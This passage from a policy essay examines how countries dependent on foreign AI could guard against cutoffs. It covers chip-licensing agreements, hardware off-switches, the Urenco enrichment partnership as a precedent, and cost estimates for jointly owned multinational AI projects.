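Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. The agreement is then stable if the first to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning, which they round to 75. They think inspections could detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance below that.

The figure of 10 per cent rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie assume that the danger would be greater without coordination. The figure of 1.5 is more of a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the highest chance of winning at which a state would still prefer the agreement falls to 56 per cent.

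The model also treats being dominated by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and can make cheating look less tempting than it is. If being dominated were worth 0.3 and the other figures stayed the same, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 68 per cent.

The paper also makes a slip in its algebra. It says that cheating is never worthwhile if *d* is greater than 1/*W*, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. When winning is worth 3, the risk of catastrophe must therefore exceed two-thirds, not one-third, to deter a bloc that is certain of victory. The slip doesn't affect the 74 per cent result.

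Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing would probably be more stable than one whose chips enforce the rules. If a state breaks a verification agreement, its rival can respond at once with unrestricted chips, whereas a state that gets around enforced rules can build a lead while its rival's chips stay restricted. Verification alone would also benefit recipients, since chips configured only for that purpose need no off-switch.

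Ordinary recipients don't appear in the model. Two blocs could keep their agreement with each other for decades and still cut off a third state that had no chance of winning the race and no way to punish them.

### How close the technology is

Ansari surveyed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rated how ready each is for use, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings below are the most relevant to cutoffs.

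| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Compute licensing through legal reporting duties | Currently deployable |
| Licence checks based on security features in commercial chips | Near-term |
| Licence checks that could resist a state with physical access to the chip | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
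| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Nobody has built a prototype of joint approval, and it is unclear what should happen if a party fails to respond. The any-one licence avoids the problem of an unresponsive party because another state can sign. It still needs a tamper-resistant chip, and Ansari found that nobody had manufactured flexHEG or Petrie's off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and governments or chipmakers may have made more progress in secret.

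Ansari doubts that any chip can be completely tamper-proof against a state, but notes that attacks on individual chips are slow and expensive. A recipient whose licences had run out might unlock a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but probably not a data centre full of them.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If serious work began now, wide deployment would come between 2032 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips with built-in flexHEG replace older ones in frontier development, or two to four years if engineers can easily fit the controls to existing designs. The two longer estimates are similar, but Aarne contributed to both, so they are not independent.

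Ansari's main objection to remote disabling is that it would give whoever controlled it great leverage over other countries, which many states would refuse to accept. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent, but it can't switch them off remotely. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed dividing the power to disable chips among several independent jurisdictions, but have not worked out the details.

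### Who would make the chips?

Sharing control of the licences does little to reassure a recipient that distrusts the manufacturer. Chinese officials questioned whether the H20 had an off-switch, which Nvidia denied, and a licensed chip would openly contain one. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the designs, putting international inspectors in the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production and inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one doctored device.

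Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock unless the two processors' results matched. This would stop either bloc from secretly evading the rules, but it could make a cutoff easier, because a bloc that had hidden a flaw in its own processor could use it to cause a mismatch and lock the device.

Even a trustworthy licence covers only chips that the recipient already has. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies could supply more. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. France could keep Brazil's chips running with a signature, but it could not replace those chips. According to a study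 that Petrie and Aarne cite, a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development about three or four years after the next one appears, although it can run modest models for longer.

Recipients would also find it harder to leave the agreement than chipmaking states would. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually withdraw by producing ordinary ones again. No state currently has the whole supply chain at home, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. If the agreement broke down anyway, chipmaking states would get unrestricted chips first, while recipients would still depend on someone to sign their licences.

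For that reason, a recipient that already owns ordinary chips should be slow to hand them over. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would return some existing chips to have flexHEG controls fitted. A recipient that agreed would exchange chips that nobody can switch off for chips that need at least one foreign government's permission, unless it was a signing state itself. It might still accept in return for newer chips or a permanent copy of a better model, but it should get these before sending the old chips back.

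## Jointly owned AI projects

A country whose chips no single state can switch off still needs a model to run on them, and it could get one by owning part of the project that trains it. But a share is of little use unless the owner also has a right to the model and can keep using it after a partner breaks the agreement. Iran owned a tenth of Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, but never received any enriched uranium from it.

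### How Urenco divides control

In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together, using gas centrifuges. The treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series' *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal interest in the joint enterprises, which became the company Urenco. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares, and two German utilities hold the rest.

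A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises Urenco but doesn't run it. The committee must decide unanimously on the sites of major plants, exports to other countries and changes in the make-up of the enterprises, including any sale of shares, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Two governments therefore can't outvote the third on these questions or sell control to an outsider without its consent.

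The treaty also requires Urenco to use its "best endeavours" to fill orders from the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. A member can turn this into a firm obligation by providing any extra finance that Urenco and the other members won't. The promise is limited, however, because a member can object to arbitration on security grounds, and since 1981 any member has been free to leave on a year's notice.

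The location of the plants may protect the owners more than these clauses do. Urenco enriches uranium in all three member countries and in the United States, whereas Eurodif had a single plant, in France. Suppose, to simplify, that three members each need a third of the fuel and each host a plant that makes a third. If one host seizes its plant, the other two can still meet their needs, and the host gains only the fuel it was already getting. If that host had all the plants, the other two would lose their entire supply, and the host could sell their share. Spreading the plants reduces both the harm from a breach and the temptation to commit one.

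Britain is now testing how far the partners' control extends. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that Britain's submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium. The treaty forbids Urenco from making such uranium for weapons but not for submarines, and it doesn't stop Britain from building a separate military plant.

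The partners could still refuse to supply the centrifuges, because Urenco and France's Orano each own half of the company that makes them. The Dutch government has indicated that it won't object. A partner in a joint AI project might likewise have a veto over what the project does, but little say over how another member uses the shared technology at home.

### Three designs for AI

Every member of a joint project can hold a complete copy of the model weights, so weights are easier to distribute than centrifuges. But training is harder to distribute, and whoever controls the training cluster can decide who gets the next model.

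Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western AI companies. The training clusters would be in the United States, where its security agencies would protect them. The US government would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the other members, which could object or leave. Members might use the finished model through a central API, or the partnership might transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. Belfield compares transferring the weights to an enrichment plant shipping reactor fuel to power stations, with inspectors watching for misuse.

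An ally with only API access would have helped pay for the model and could still lose it within minutes. An ally with the weights could keep the current model but would depend on Washington for the next one. The partnership might also absorb members' own frontier projects as it grew, partly by getting priority for the best chips. An ally that later fell out with Washington would then have no programme of its own to return to. Belfield mentions the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

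*The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), written just after the June order, proposes a jointly owned AI company without the United States. Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. The member governments would pay most of the initial cost and own shares in the company, which would have strong technical leaders and data centres in several countries. Other states could buy guaranteed access without full voting rights.

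The third design comes from Uppsala University in Sweden. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) proposes that a few mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data, then admit more members as their institutions mature. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity, for example, while another member contributed chips. The partnership would guarantee its members access to its models. Members would also have a say in training, which buyers of American AI lack. That matters to anyone who worries about the safety of the models.

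Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey build on *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo that Hatz co-wrote. The blueprint suggests a few core facilities, fewer than there are members. It lets the founders decide whether to license the models, release them openly or run them centrally and give members access. The strength of the access guarantee would depend on that choice, since a member without its own copy would rely on whichever country hosted the service.

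| Project | Who would control the weights | Where the chips would be | Who could exclude a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied partnership | The partnership, under American leadership; licensed bodies in member states might hold copies | United States | In practice, the US government |
| Leicht's middle-power project | A company owned mainly by the member governments | Several member countries | Unspecified; a member that left early would lose its investment |
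| Uppsala partnership | For the founders to decide | Sites in several member countries | For the founders to decide |

### What $500 billion would pay for

Leicht estimates that his project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of this, $275–300 billion would pay for 3 million Nvidia Blackwell or similar chips and the data centres to house them, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. He says his figures could be well off but are probably of the right order of magnitude.

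Staff would cost another $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay without offering shares that might soon become very valuable. Buying parts of existing AI companies would cost about $25 billion, and temporary computing power another $25 billion. Leicht also sets aside $80 billion for electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and other ways of keeping voters' support, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes".

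He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. Until it had good coding agents of its own, it would have to rent them from the American companies it was meant to replace, at a cost of perhaps $3 billion over the first 18 months.

Leicht expects some readers to treat all this as a plan and others as proof that the idea is impossible. He predicts that governments won't attempt it. In practice he favours managing dependence through access deals, such as the compute-for-access contracts he proposes.

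### The chips would still come from abroad

Until recently, a frontier training run needed most of its chips in one place. Distributed training lets data centres in several countries share the work. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically combine their changes, so they don't have to exchange data after every step. Recent versions can also continue when some machines fail. If they can also continue when a whole site goes offline, a member that unplugged its data centre might slow a training run without ending it.

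This would let an AI project spread across several sites, as Urenco's plants are, but it wouldn't supply any chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, estimate that Europe had operational capacity equal to about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. They expect about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States by 2030. A Blackwell chip does the work of at least two H100s, so Leicht's project alone would need nearly twice the capacity that Europe is likely to have by then. No one has demonstrated the newest distributed methods at the scale of the largest frontier models either.

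The United States could refuse to sell the chips, and it may also gain more power over rented ones. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) reports that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology. A project that rented chips while building its own data centres might therefore need permission from Washington at the start.

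Leicht's answer is what he calls a coercion shield. If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps Asian memory chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs these supplies, would lobby for the project. He admits that the plan is risky and would use up leverage that might otherwise help the coalition secure access to American models. Brookings advises against using these supplies as leverage because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It recommends stockpiling chips, which would help keep existing services running but probably couldn't sustain several years of frontier training.

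### Buying off members one at a time

Washington could undermine the coalition by offering just one member large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht thinks Britain would be a likely target and isn't sure it would refuse.

Governments may also face pressure before they join such a project. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The draft says that members of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power AI project. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all signed Pax Silica. Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

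Leicht would discourage defection by having members commit most of their money, staff and computing access in advance, in a form they couldn't take back if they left. Suppose a member has paid in $20 billion and expects $30 billion in benefits from staying, and Washington offers it $15 billion to leave. Leaving is worth $35 billion if the member can withdraw its money, but only $15 billion if it can't, so it should stay only if the money is locked in.

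This works better for money than for data centres. A government can't easily recover cash it has paid to a company abroad, but it can seize a data centre on its own soil or cut off its electricity. The project would have to spread its chips widely enough to survive losing any one host country.

A member that commits resources irrevocably also gives its partners leverage over it. Once it has paid its $20 billion, the others could demand another $5 billion or deny it the next model. A government should therefore insist on an equally irrevocable right to the models it has helped pay for, with a copy of the weights and enough chips at home to run them.

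### Voting without losing access

Urenco's unanimity rule protects each member from the others, but it could paralyse an AI project. One government, perhaps under American pressure, could hold up a training run while competitors released two new models.

Brookings would require a supermajority for major spending, so that no single member could dominate the project or block it. Access to shared computing power and models would depend on continued contributions. This condition is a reasonable way to stop free-riding, but a government that missed a payment during a recession might lose its AI when it could least afford a replacement. A safer arrangement would let a supermajority decide on spending and future training runs, but not on a member's right to keep using models it had already paid for.

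The US government is unlikely to accept either voting rule for Belfield's partnership. He expects it to insist on the final say, because it wouldn't want allies to outvote it on something so important to its security. The allies' main protection would be their ability to leave and take their money, talent or chipmaking supplies with them.

### Would a joint model be worth the money?

Leicht's $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year. If the project's only benefit were protection against a cutoff, and the chance of a cutoff were 5 per cent a year, each cutoff would have to cost the members $2.5 trillion to justify the expense. That is roughly a tenth of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. A permanent cutoff might do that much damage once their economies ran on frontier AI, but a repeat of June's nineteen-day cutoff would not. The calculation somewhat understates the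 project's value, since the governments would also own a potentially valuable company.

The partners might also spend the money and still fall behind. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the case for building another general-purpose model. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, suggest that the EU try to become indispensable to other countries' supply chains rather than sovereign in every part of AI.

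Leicht goes further and argues that a joint project that trails the frontier isn't worth pursuing as a route to sovereignty. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, a weaker model won't protect the countries that built it, and if access stays open, they can import better models for less.

His argument leaves out the case a fallback is meant for, when access is open for years and then stops for a few months, or for one country. A hospital network could get through such a cutoff with a model six months behind the frontier. The blueprint says that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful, and that even an unsuccessful one would leave its members with skilled researchers, data and infrastructure. But it also says that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the dependence it warns about, which weakens its case for settling for less.

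A fallback would cost much less than matching the leading models. The blueprint projects about $20.6 billion for a leading computing cluster in 2028 and $6.6 billion for a leading training run. Leicht rightly objects that such figures leave out most of the experiments and staff, but a project that accepted a lag could do without some of those. For now, a country can get a similar fallback by downloading an open-weight model. A joint model would be worth tens of billions of dollars mainly because its owners would still have a right to the next version if China and the United States stopped releasing open-weight models.

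Governments have begun to share computers on a much smaller scale. Canada joined the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, Europe's supercomputing partnership, on 30 October 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to use JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 AI chips, less than 1 per cent of the number in Leicht's plan.
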